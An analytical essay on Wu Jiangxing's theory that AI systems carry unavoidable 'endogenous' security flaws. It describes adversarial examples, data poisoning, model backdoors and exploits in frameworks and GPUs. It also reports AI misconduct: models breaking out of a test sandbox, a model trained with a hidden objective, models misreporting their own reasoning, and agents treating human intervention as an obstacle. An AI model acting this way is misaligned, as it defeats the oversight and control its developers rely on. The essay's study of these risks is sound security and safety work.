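# Wu Jiangxing on the inherent security flaws of artificial intelligence

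## What is an endogenous security problem, and why does Wu say it cannot be removed?

Wu Jiangxing (邬江兴, born 1953) is a Chinese engineer who built telephone exchanges before he turned to computer security. He argues that every computing system has security problems that arise from its own design and parts. He calls these problems endogenous and says nobody can remove them completely. He and his colleagues have since extended the argument to deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots and image recognisers. They say an AI system has the flaws of the software and chips it runs on, as well as others found only in learned models. If they are right, finding and patching flaws one at a time will never make AI safe, and engineers should design systems that keep working correctly despite their flaws.

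In *科技创新，弯道超车不如换道冲锋*, a profile for the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News, 张 (2024) writes that Wu joined the army at sixteen, started in computers as a data-entry clerk and taught himself to repair them. His first major success came in 1991 with the HJD04, a digital telephone exchange for ten thousand lines. The state had cancelled a fast computer he was helping to design, and Wu wondered whether he could use the same plans to build "a computer that makes phone calls". About two hundred people built it in a little over two years for six million yuan. Its architecture made up for poor parts, and Wu now proposes roughly the same approach to security.

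Wu moved into security around 2013, the year he stepped down as president of the army's Information Engineering University. His team had just finished a prototype computer that rearranges its own structure to suit the task, an idea they named "mimic computing" after the mimic octopus, and Wu applied it to defence against attacks. He told Zhang that no one could find all the security holes in a system.

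Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Wu Jiangxing* (2023) lists Wu as president of the National Digital Switching System Engineering and Technological R&D Center and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The editorial board page for *Security and Safety (S&S)* on ScienceOpen places the centre in Zhengzhou and lists Wu as the centre's director and the journal's editor-in-chief. His New Year editorial, *Opportunities and challenges of security and safety in AI-empowered ecological construction* (2026), also lists affiliations with Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, Songshan Laboratory in Zhengzhou and Fudan University in Shanghai. He led the Purple Mountain team that developed a server with a built-in defence mechanism, according to China Daily's *Chinese lab develops server resistant to cyber attacks*.

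### How a deep learning model comes about

A deep learning model performs a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has billions of weights, and a training program sets them rather than a person. The program starts with random weights, gives the model an example, and uses a formula called the loss function to measure how far the output is from the desired one. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the process with more examples. A chatbot's model first learns this way to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers or actions and a reward function scores the results.

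An engineer can read every weight in the finished model and still not know why it gave a particular answer, because no weight corresponds to a rule that somebody wrote. This is why such a model is called a "black box". Zeng Yi of Renmin University told a forum in Beijing that a large model's behaviour comes from its training data and reflects the statistics of internet text rather than values the model has formed for itself (招, 刘 and 孔, 2026, *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*). Several scholars there thought that absolute safety would be hard to achieve for AI.

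### What counts as endogenous

Wu set out his theory in *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security* (2022), which he wrote alone. The journal *Engineering* received the paper in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The paper hardly discusses AI beyond a remark that polluted data can make an algorithm produce skewed results.

The theory starts from the claim that any piece of hardware, software or algorithm has side effects or hidden "dark functions" besides the function its designers wanted, and that something may trigger them. Wu's narrow definition of an endogenous security problem covers unintended side effects, natural failures and vulnerabilities, such as the one a programmer creates by forgetting to check the length of an input. His general definition also covers anything a designer deliberately added and hid from the user, including backdoors such as a secret maintenance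 password in a router.

A "dark function" can be defined fairly exactly as a system's capacity to compute something that its user has ruled out. A synopsis from Dartmouth's computer science department describes an exploit, the input or program that an attacker uses, as a proof by construction that a system can perform a computation people trusted it to be incapable of.

The definition is broad, perhaps too broad. Fang Binxing, a security researcher at Guangzhou University and also a member of the Academy of Engineering, argued in November 2026 that the central danger of AI is agents (AI systems that plan and act by themselves) doing things that people neither expected nor authorised, rather than a defect in the technology (肖, 2026, *如何给智能体划边界？*). He blames training with reward functions, which he says score only the outcome and so weaken safety constraints, whereas a loss function holds a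 model to a proper process. The contrast is loose, because a loss function scores outputs too, but rewarding results can favour shortcuts. Fang proposes limits on agents' authority. An agent may plan but not rewrite its final goals, improve itself but not approve the improvement, use resources but not set up a loop of expansion, and call tools but not widen its own permissions.

In Wu's terms, an agent that exceeds its authority is showing a side effect of its design, so the danger Fang describes is also endogenous. The two therefore disagree partly about terms, though their terms lead engineers to different repairs. An incident that 招 and colleagues mention fits both accounts. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents exceeded their authority, and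 gaps in the barriers around them made this possible.

Wu lists four characteristics of endogenous problems.

- **Necessity.** Vulnerabilities multiply as code grows longer and more complex, and long supply chains offer many places to insert a backdoor.
- **Contingency.** Flaws are bound to exist and to come to light, but when, where and how is an accident.
- **Dependence on time and observer.** A system that looks safe today may not look safe tomorrow, or to somebody else, or in another environment.
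- **Uncertainty.** Wu borrows here from the economist Frank Knight, who kept the word "risk" for cases with a known probability distribution and "uncertainty" for cases without one.

Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is the most useful item in the list. A disk failure is a risk because the manufacturer can state its rate from records. An attack through a flaw unknown to defenders is an uncertainty because it has no such rate. In his companion paper, *Problems and solutions regarding generalized functional safety in cyberspace* (2022), Wu points out that a control system may keep its very high reliability figure until an attack succeeds, at which point the figure becomes meaningless. But uncertainty, like contingency and dependence on the observer, concerns what people know about flaws, and only necessity concerns whether the flaws must exist.

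Wu gives a philosophical argument and an engineering argument that endogenous security problems are unavoidable. The philosophical argument comes from Hegel, who Wu says called contradiction "the root of all movements and vitality". Wu reasons that everything has contradictory sides, so every function has a bad side along with its good one. In the companion paper he likens this to a congenital genetic defect, and adds that internal causes do harm only when external ones act on them, an idea Chinese readers will know from Mao Zedong's essay *On Contradiction*.

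The principle that every function has a side effect establishes very little, because the side effect may be harmless or out of an attacker's reach. A processor gives off heat as it adds two numbers, but in most settings that is only a cooling problem. An engineer also can't use the principle to judge which systems are worse than others, since it applies equally to all of them, including any that Wu might build. Wu accepts this about his own design, and writes that it cannot completely prevent attacks that defeat all its components in the same way.

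### The argument from engineering

The engineering argument is better. Wu spreads it over the two papers of 2022, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Programmers make mistakes, and more code means more mistakes. A modern car runs on tens or even hundreds of millions of lines.
2. Designers, toolmakers, factories and service firms in many countries have a hand in each product. No country can control the whole chain alone, so none can exclude backdoors by management.
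3. No available method finds every vulnerability and backdoor in a complex system.
4. Patches and security products are themselves code, and may bring in new flaws. Wu calls the question of whether the added protection is itself secure the "soul question".
5. An attacker needs only one serious flaw that the defenders have missed. Patching therefore cannot finish the job.

Wu concludes that designers should stop trying to remove flaws from components and look for a structure that tolerates flawed ones. He proposes dynamic heterogeneous redundancy, in which several different components do the same job and the system compares their outputs.

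Wu's argument is hard to fault as an account of large systems. If a car has a hundred million lines of code and one exploitable flaw in every ten thousand, it has ten thousand flaws, and a team that finds 99% of them still leaves a hundred. The rates here are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. Wu's point about added protection is also strong. He observes that a mathematically robust cipher may still fail because the machine running it is not robust, and that somebody has to vouch for the component that all the other checks in a "trusted computing" system depend on.

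Wu writes that endogenous problems cannot be completely eliminated "at the theoretical and engineering levels", but the premises describe current technology and practice, so they cannot establish what is possible in theory. The Chinese abstract, *网络空间内生安全* (2022), has the same phrase (在理论和工程层面), so the wording is not a translation error. The rule that flaws grow with code describes an average over programs written with ordinary care, and it does not show that a small program written with extraordinary care must have flaws. The supply-chain premise depends on trade arrangements, which could change. Self-sufficiency would not settle the matter anyway, since a domestic engineer can plant a backdoor and a buyer can sometimes inspect a foreign part. The companion paper limits the claim that no method finds every flaw to "at this stage" and "at least for the foreseeable future".

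Wu's remarks on contingency further weaken his claim that endogenous security problems cannot be removed. He says that things can always be known and that the discovery of vulnerabilities is inevitable. But a finished program has a finite number of lines. If every flaw in it will eventually be found, an owner who stopped adding features and repaired each flaw correctly would run out of flaws. In practice, repairs create new flaws, and the owner cannot tell which discovery was the last. These are serious obstacles, but they don't prove that removing every flaw is impossible.

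In January 2026 Wu offered something closer to a reason in principle. 马 (2026), in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, a report for the Global Times, quotes him telling a conference in Chengdu that the computers and operating systems under AI rest on stored-program control, and so cannot rule out design weaknesses. A stored-program computer keeps instructions in the same kind of memory as data, so an attacker may be able to pass off data as instructions. Johnson (2021), in *Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers?*, found that crafted data could make even a universal Turing machine, the simplest abstract model of a general-purpose computer, run code of the attacker's choosing. However, the flaw was an accident in one particular machine, published by Marvin Minsky in 1967, and does not show that every stored-program machine must have one.

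### What computability theory adds

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, provides a stronger argument for impossibility. It concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. The journalist Simson Garfinkel presented this argument to a business audience in *Ruling over unruly programs* (2003).

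The proof starts by supposing that a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever send out the user's password. For any program P, we can write a new program that first simulates P in a sealed compartment and then, if P finishes, sends out the password. The new program leaks the password if and only if P finishes, so the checker could also determine, for every P, whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

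*Modeling Computer Insecurity* (Engle, Whalen and Bishop, 2008) works out the consequences for security in more detail. In its model, which is based on the universal Turing machine, a procedure can always decide whether a machine's current configuration is secure. No procedure can confirm every secure machine as secure, but one can eventually identify any insecure machine, though it may run for ever on a secure one. Software testing has a similar asymmetry, since one failed test proves that a flaw exists but even a million passed tests don't prove that there are none.

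A 2026 Chinese paper, *基于可判定性理论的人工智能系统安全风险分类* ("A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory"), sorts AI risks along the same lines. Level R1 covers decidable questions, for which engineers can prove safety in advance. At R2 they can only find out afterwards that a system is unsafe, and at R3 they have no guarantee of finding out at all. The general question that Engle and colleagues studied belongs at R2. The paper places every security problem that engineering can solve at R1 and finds that AI has not yet reached R3. It recommends shifting from proof in advance to control during operation, through gates, rollback, isolation, graded permissions, people in the loop and, as a last resort, a kill switch. These controls act from outside the system. Wu starts from a similar impossibility but proposes a structure inside the system, so the impossibility alone is not a reason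 to prefer his solution to external controls.

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for judging every program, but people can still prove a particular program correct, especially one written with the proof in mind. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel that runs on ordinary stored-program computers. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C meet a formal specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, whole classes of common vulnerabilities, such as writing past the end of a buffer, cannot occur in that code.

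Wu could fairly reply that the 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct, so it only moved the endogenous problem to them. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks of 2018 showed how much a processor can leak even when the software running on it follows its specification. The proof also took about twenty person-years for a program that is tiny compared with the software in a car, but the labor required is an engineering limit, and it falls over time. Wu's conclusion holds for large systems as companies now build and buy them. He has not shown that it holds in theory for every possible system, and seL4 is a counterexample for the code of single components.

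Deep learning does not fit neatly on either side. One pass through a trained network always ends after a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem does not apply, and a question such as "can any change of less than one per cent to this picture alter the answer?" is decidable. Answering it may still take an impractical amount of computation. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that such questions are NP-complete for a common type of network, so every method then known could need time exponential in the size of the network. The lack of a specification is probably the greater difficulty. Klein's team could prove seL4 correct because they had first written down, in logic, what a kernel should do, but nobody has done the same for what a stop sign looks like or what makes an answer fair. The "three inabilities", the flaws that Wu's group attributes to deep learning itself, stem from this lack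 of a specification.

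## What does the diagnosis say is wrong inside deep learning models?

Wu's group sorts the endogenous problems of an AI system into two kinds. Common problems come from the software and chips the system runs on, so any other program on the same machine would share them. Individual problems come from deep learning itself and would remain even if both the software and the chips were perfect.

*Harnessing dynamic heterogeneous redundancy to empower deep learning safety and security* (2024) gives the fullest account of the individual problems. Zhang, Chen and Huang wrote it with others at Wu's centre, Purple Mountain Laboratories and four universities. The journal's citation gives only those three names before "et al.", so it is safer to credit the wording to the group than to Wu, who may or may not be a co-author.

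They trace the individual problems to three "inabilities", which they liken to genetic defects. Non-interpretability means that people cannot trace how a model learned something or why it gave an output. Non-recognizability means that a model cannot tell whether its own output is correct, fair or acceptable. Non-inferability means that a model cannot reason soundly about things unlike its training data, including threats that nobody has met yet. (The paper's introduction has "non-identifiability" for this last one, but the argument in the body is about inference.)

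*On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* (Huang, Zheng and Shang, 2023), also written with colleagues from Wu's centre, had already separated common from individual problems. It described the individual problems through the attacks that exploit them, and added a class for the consequences, such as an attacker tampering with what a system does in a factory or hospital. The 2024 paper goes further by naming causes, which can be tested against evidence.

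Wu's own recent writing is less specific. In his January 2026 editorial, he lists data leakage, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, untraceable machine-written content, and robots that make unsafe decisions by themselves. He warns that these risks can cascade from one system to the next. He also wants the journal to favour work on AI's "inherent individual or systemic security challenges", so he still holds to something like the split. The three inabilities do not appear in the editorial or in the abstract for his talk on trustworthy AI in Hefei University of Technology's *Academic Report Notices* (2025), which mentions data privacy, adversarial attacks and robustness.

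Other Chinese researchers share parts of the diagnosis. Huawei's *AI安全白皮书* ("AI Security White Paper") names machine learning's complexity and lack of interpretability as the root cause of its security holes. Liu, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, put uninterpretable models first among their sources of risk, ahead of unreliable algorithms and hardware and uncontrollable machine consciousness. The philosopher Xu Meng, in *Before Ethical Thoughts*, counts data dependence, bias and the black box as "congenital" technical defects, and argues that critics should treat them as engineering problems before moral ones.

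### A rival use of "endogenous"

Jia Kun, Fang Binxing and colleagues also call some risks endogenous in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (2026), but they classify risks by what triggers them. A risk is endogenous if the model produces it without a malicious outsider. Their examples are hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias, overconfidence about its own abilities, and leaks of private information. If somebody triggers the harm on purpose, it is an "application" risk. They put adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors in this category, while Wu's group classifies all three under the model's own defects.

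Fooling a car by putting stickers on a stop sign takes both an attacker and a classifier that stickers can fool. Jia and colleagues treat this as an application risk because it involves an attacker, while Wu's group attributes it to a flaw in the classifier. This choice affects the remedy. For application risks, Jia and colleagues recommend barriers such as supply-chain checks on training data and filters on what users type, and they reserve model improvements mainly for endogenous risks. Wu's group expects attackers to get around each barrier in turn.

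A test from October 2025 supports Wu's group on this point. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences for language models. Most of the defences had been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Jia and colleagues sorted 523 cases from 2021 to 2024 into 255 endogenous and 268 application risks. Six language models filled in a standard card for each case, and human experts reviewed the cards on which the models disagreed. The near-even split is weak evidence of how often each kind of risk occurs, because the cases came from research papers and incident databases, which record what interests researchers and reporters. Jia and colleagues also took the two categories from their own theory before sorting the cases.

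Fang has since changed his terms. The joint framework counts a model's unplanned behaviour as endogenous, which would include an AI agent overstepping its authority with no outsider involved. But in his November 2026 talk, as reported by Song Yajuan, Fang called this danger "derivative". He added that an agent needs no consciousness to resist people, because it will treat human intervention as an obstacle once its goal outweighs its constraints.

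### Three attacks and their causes

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A driver would still have stopped, but the team's classifier misclassified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 85% of video frames from a moving car.

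Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Zhang and colleagues use the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Users sent it abusive messages, and within 16 hours it was posting abuse of its own. The example is imperfect because Tay posted some of the worst messages when users told it to repeat their words, which involves no learning.

A backdoor in a model is a hidden response to a chosen trigger. In 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg built one into a network that recognised American road signs. The network worked normally until a particular small sticker appeared on a stop sign, which it then identified as a speed limit sign. The backdoor still caused errors after they retrained the network on Swedish signs. An attacker can install a backdoor by poisoning the training data or, with access to the finished model, by changing its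 weights.

Zhang and colleagues blame the three inabilities together for these attacks, without matching each attack to one inability, but their text suggests a rough pairing. Non-interpretability hides a backdoor from the people who inspect the model. Non-recognizability lets poisoned data through, because the model has no standard of its own for judging the data. Adversarial examples exploit non-inferability, the model's poor reasoning about unfamiliar inputs.

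This explains why attacks go unnoticed better than it explains why they work. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found a more direct cause of adversarial examples in 2019. They altered pictures very slightly so that a model mistook dogs for cats, for example. They then labelled each picture with the model's mistake and trained a new model on only these pictures. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new model recognised animals in unaltered pictures far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about cats, in patterns that people do not see. On this account, the model has learned its data well but is vulnerable because it relies on different evidence from ours.

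Zhang and colleagues also argue from history that improving a single model will never be enough, because each defence has provoked a new attack. They propose combining several different models instead. But the failure of past defences doesn't prove that every future one will fail. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues provided a partial counterexample for small alterations, using a method called randomized smoothing. Their program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has a single model classify them all, and takes the most common answer. If that answer's lead is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no alteration below a certain size can change the result, whatever the attack. The program estimates the lead by sampling, so the guarantee carries a small, known chance of error. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it classified about half of the test pictures correctly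 with such a guarantee. The guarantee covered only tiny alterations, which would not include stickers on a sign.

### Can people see why a model gave an answer?

Zhang and colleagues write that it is still unclear how deep learning acquires knowledge, and that this makes faults hard to locate. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which partly shows how a model reaches an answer. They trained a substitute network to imitate the model's internal calculations using "features", units that are off most of the time and tend to respond to something a person can name. They then traced which features fed which others as the model produced a particular answer, and tested the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model. When they asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for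 Texas became active and led to "Austin". After they swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

So people can sometimes explain why a model gave an output. The researchers reported a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours. They also explained only individual answers, and barely addressed the other half of non-interpretability, which is how the model learned to produce them.

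An October 2025 study of data poisoning shows why that other half matters. Alexandra Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of four sizes on data containing a small number of corrupted documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model, with 13 billion weights, was trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The gibberish was harmless and the models were small by current standards, so the number may not hold for a subtler backdoor in a frontier model.

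Inspectors can sometimes find what training has hidden. In another study of March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. This result counts against a strict reading of non-interpretability. It also means that most users of AI, who rent models over the internet, are much worse placed than the developers to find hidden objectives.

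An easier way to follow a model's thinking is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But circuit-tracing researchers had already found that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

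This route is getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute judges that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that non-interpretability is a matter of degree but still serious. Researchers have better instruments than Zhang and colleagues allowed for, but less visible reasoning to examine.

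### Can a model tell when it is wrong?

Tay posted abuse because nothing in it separated acceptable messages from unacceptable ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this case that deep learning models in general cannot recognise whether an output is correct or fair, and say that no effective technical solution exists. The Tay example is out of date as a description of chatbots in 2026. Developers now train models to refuse most such material, though determined users can still get round the training.

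The group's definitions are somewhat inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues say that whether a use of AI is legal is not an endogenous matter, because that depends on laws and morals outside the model. Yet they count a failure to match human values as endogenous, even though values are also outside the model. The claim that a problem is endogenous is easier to defend when the problem is about correctness.

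In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues connected errors in writing with errors in judging. Suppose a model has to sort statements, half valid and half false, using only the probability it would assign to writing each one. They proved that the model produces false statements at a rate at least about twice its error rate on this sorting test. (The bound has correction terms, which are small if false answers far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.) A model that missorts 10% of the statements will therefore get roughly 20% or more of its own statements wrong. Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. They blame benchmarks that reward guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know".

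That supports a weaker version of non-recognizability, that models judge their own output imperfectly. The strong version, that they cannot judge it at all, was already doubtful in 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked language models how likely their own answers were to be true. The estimates were fairly accurate on many kinds of question, and larger models did better. The University of Cambridge's *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI* describes a stricter limit. For certain problems no algorithm can exist, and recognising a mistake can sometimes be harder than producing a correct result. This applies to particular classes of problem and doesn't show that models are generally unable to recognise their errors.

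Recent evidence on open-ended work is worse for the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. The tasks came from a single employer, but this preference is close to what Zhang and colleagues describe, and it appeared in some of the most capable models available.

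The failure matters most when the reader can't judge the answer either. Jia and colleagues cite a test in which a search engine's chatbot answered questions about fifty common prescription drugs. Experts thought that 22% of the answers they assessed could lead to serious harm or death. The answers were fluent, so an ordinary patient would have little reason to doubt them.

Outside checks don't easily fill the gap. Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, a way of proving that a system obeys a specification. He told a Shanghai conference that model checking could not verify rules such as "never harm humans" or "maintain fairness" in a neural network. According to Harry Wu (2025) in *Turing Award Laureate*, his reason was that we have no mathematical model of such systems. But a network's weights are an exact, though vast, mathematical description of it, so the greater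 obstacle is again the lack of a specification, here of "harm" or "fairness".

### Can a model deal with what it has never seen?

Zhang and colleagues make their boldest claim under non-inferability. They grant that deep learning is good at finding patterns in known data, but write that models "do not actually generate new knowledge". That is now plainly false. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls these the two big open problems in the field.

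One of them concerns polyhedra, solids with flat faces, in any number of dimensions. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners are connected by a path along the edges whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. The mathematician Gil Kalai, who had worked on the question for decades, reported the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (November 2026), and the proof passed Lean, a program that checks each logical step. No training text can have contained the answer, because nobody had it. Most human proofs recombine known techniques, so a defender of the group who said the model did only that would no longer be describing a difference between models and people.

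Zhang and colleagues also claim, more narrowly, that deep learning cannot infer the existence of uncertain security threats from existing knowledge. If this means that a model never finds an unknown threat, it is wrong too, and hard to reconcile with Wu's own speech of October 2026. According to Guo Songqiao (2026) of the news agency Cailian, Wu said in that speech that AI-driven attacks were passing the limits of human experts.

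The claim holds if it means that nobody can guarantee how a model will handle a new kind of threat. If a developer tests an attack detector on 10,000 examples drawn at random from some source, the measured error rate will, with high confidence, be within a percentage point or two of the true rate for that source. But an attacker can send something from a different source, which that guarantee doesn't cover. 招 and colleagues report that Zeng Yi's team has a list of 176 kinds of bad human behaviour, of which current models have shown fewer than thirty. Zeng considers the rest to be risks that have yet to surface. Some of them may never surface, and we can't tell which from the tests so far.

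But the same is true of a human guard or a conventional virus scanner. Under the group's own classification, a weakness that deep learning shares with every other defence should count as a common problem, so the valid part of the non-inferability claim is not specific to deep learning.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that deep learning cannot solve its own security problems alone. The Hirsch result partly supports this. The model found the disproof, but Lean, which is ordinary software written by people, confirmed it. Lean could do so because mathematicians had stated the conjecture exactly. Nobody can state every threat to a deployed model that exactly.

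## What weaknesses do AI systems inherit from software, chips and suppliers?

Few organisations that run an AI system have written much of it. A hospital that wants a chatbot for its staff might download a model and run it with a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which supplies routines for training and running models. The framework calls on dozens of smaller libraries. A driver then passes the arithmetic to a graphics chip (GPU), which one company designed and another made in a different country. Wu's group uses the term "common problems" for flaws in any of this supporting software or hardware. An attacker who exploits one can steal from the AI system, alter it or shut it down, even if the model itself is sound.

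A public test in China gives a rough idea of how common these problems are compared with flaws in the models themselves. In 2025 the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, had outside hackers attack fifteen AI products from ten Chinese companies. It announced in September that they had found 281 flaws, 177 of them specific to large models. The other 104, or 37%, were ordinary flaws that any online service might have. The hackers attacked finished products rather than the frameworks and chips beneath them, so the test probably undercounts ordinary flaws.

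### Frameworks and libraries

According to the group's 2024 paper, GitHub, where TensorFlow's developers publish their code, had listed more than a hundred TensorFlow vulnerabilities since 2020. The paper also reports that in 2021 the Chinese security company 360 found over 150 flaws in seven frameworks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, and over 200 more in the outside code the frameworks depend on.

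These counts show that there are many flaws, but they are a poor measure of danger. They rise when people search harder, so a project with a long public list may be safer than one whose owners never looked. Many of TensorFlow's entries describe a crash on malformed input, which matters only if an outsider can supply that input. 360 also sells security services, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. In November 2026 it claimed that its AI flaw-finding system had found more than 15,000 flaws, some in AI tools such as OpenAI's Codex, according to 财经网's *从AI应用到AI安全攻防，360“AI+安全”创新成果亮相乌镇* (2026), a company press release.

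The group writes that attacks published in 2017 confirmed 360's result. The attacks came from a study of three frameworks by Qixue Xiao and colleagues, some of whom worked at 360, so the confirmation isn't independent. But the study clearly shows how a common problem works. TensorFlow at the time had about 887,000 lines of code and relied on 97 other packages. Many AI programs used the OpenCV library to load images for the model. A malformed file could make OpenCV write past the end of its allotted memory, and a careful attacker could use the overflow to overwrite the model's answer or take over the computer. Overwriting the answer misclassifies the image, as an adversarial example does, but the fault lies outside the model and a programmer can fix it by adding a length check.

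A buyer can read the source code of the main frameworks, keep an inventory of every package, compare it with public lists of known flaws and install the updates. These checks don't find flaws that nobody has reported, and they can miss a swapped component. For example, PyTorch's developers kept a package called torchtriton on their own server. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package of the same name to PyPI, the public library of Python packages, and the installer installed the public copy instead. Reading every line of PyTorch would not have revealed the swap. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux also installed a program that collected login keys and other files and sent them away.

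AI coding tools have since added another layer to check. The targets at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest in May 2026, included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The organiser, Trend Micro (2026), traced their weaknesses to developer tools with too much power and to users who trusted the AI agents too much.

### Graphics chips and drivers

The hardware evidence in the 2024 paper contains a mistake. The group writes that the most severe flaws in GPUs were Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018, and that they affected NVIDIA's GeForce, Tesla, GRID, NVS and Quadro lines. Both flaws are in central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a computer's operating system. To save time, a CPU carries out some instructions before determining whether the program needs them, and discards the results of any it doesn't need. The discarded work leaves traces in the chip's fast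 memory, and an attacker's program can deduce secrets from them by timing its reads of different addresses.

In its 2018 notice, NVIDIA wrote that it believed its GPU hardware was "immune", then listed driver updates for GeForce, Quadro, NVS, Tesla and GRID. The group names the same five product lines, so somebody probably mistook a list of updated drivers for a list of flawed chips. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Patches Drivers Against Meltdown And Spectre* that NVIDIA updated its drivers because it also makes software, and everyone who writes software had to patch it against the CPU flaws. The misreading had already appeared that week in Reuters' *Nvidia Now Has a Software Patch for the Spectre Chip Flaw* (2018).

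The mistake only slightly weakens the group's argument. Every AI server has a CPU beside its GPUs, so an AI system can still inherit Meltdown or Spectre. SecurityWeek also noted that some NVIDIA products combine several components, including an Arm CPU, on one chip.

The group's other hardware example from 2018 is sound. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, found three ways for one program to spy on another through a shared NVIDIA GPU, by watching its memory use or its performance counters. They could tell which websites a person visited and infer details of another user's neural network in a data centre. NVIDIA later patched a leak of this kind along with seven other driver flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Patches Eight Security Vulnerabilities Across Most Product Lines*, users still had to take further steps against the leak after installing the update.

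A flaw in a GPU's memory can ruin a model. In 2025 Chris Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto attacked an NVIDIA A6000 by repeatedly reading the same rows of memory until electrical disturbance flipped a bit in a neighbouring row. A model stores each weight in a form of scientific notation, so flipping the top bit of the exponent in a 16-bit weight can multiply the weight by 65,536. One such flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The attacker has to share the GPU with the victim. Error-correcting memory stops the attack but slows the chip by up to 10%.

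The software around the chip is often an easier target. Cloud companies run each customer's programs in a container, a sealed-off compartment, and use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to give the container access to the GPU. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw in this toolkit. The toolkit ran a setup program with full control of the server, but let the customer's container set some of that program's options, including which library it loaded first. With three lines in a configuration file, a customer could make the program load their own library and take over the server, along with other customers' models and data.

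Buyers who own their hardware can read the maker's notices, update the driver and switch on error correction, but they cannot inspect the design of a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Since 2022, NVIDIA has published the source code for part of its Linux driver, but not for the firmware inside the GPU. Customers who rent GPUs must also trust the cloud company to update the toolkit.

### Downloaded models and datasets

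Opening a downloaded model can run an attacker's code before anyone uses the model, even though it is mostly a list of numbers. PyTorch has traditionally saved models in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the data, and a computer that opens the file follows those instructions. An attacker can therefore hide a program in a model and post it on a site such as Hugging Face. PyTorch's developers added a restricted loading mode to prevent this, but in April 2025 they disclosed that a crafted file could run an attacker's code in that mode too, and told users to upgrade. Wu's "soul question", whether the added protection is itself secure, applies here.

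A newer format, safetensors, avoids the problem more thoroughly because its files hold only numbers and labels. This is some evidence against Wu, since designers removed a class of flaw by giving up a feature that models didn't need. A buyer can insist on safetensors and check a digital signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. Neither precaution reveals a backdoor that the model learned from its training data, because that backdoor is in the weights rather than in code.

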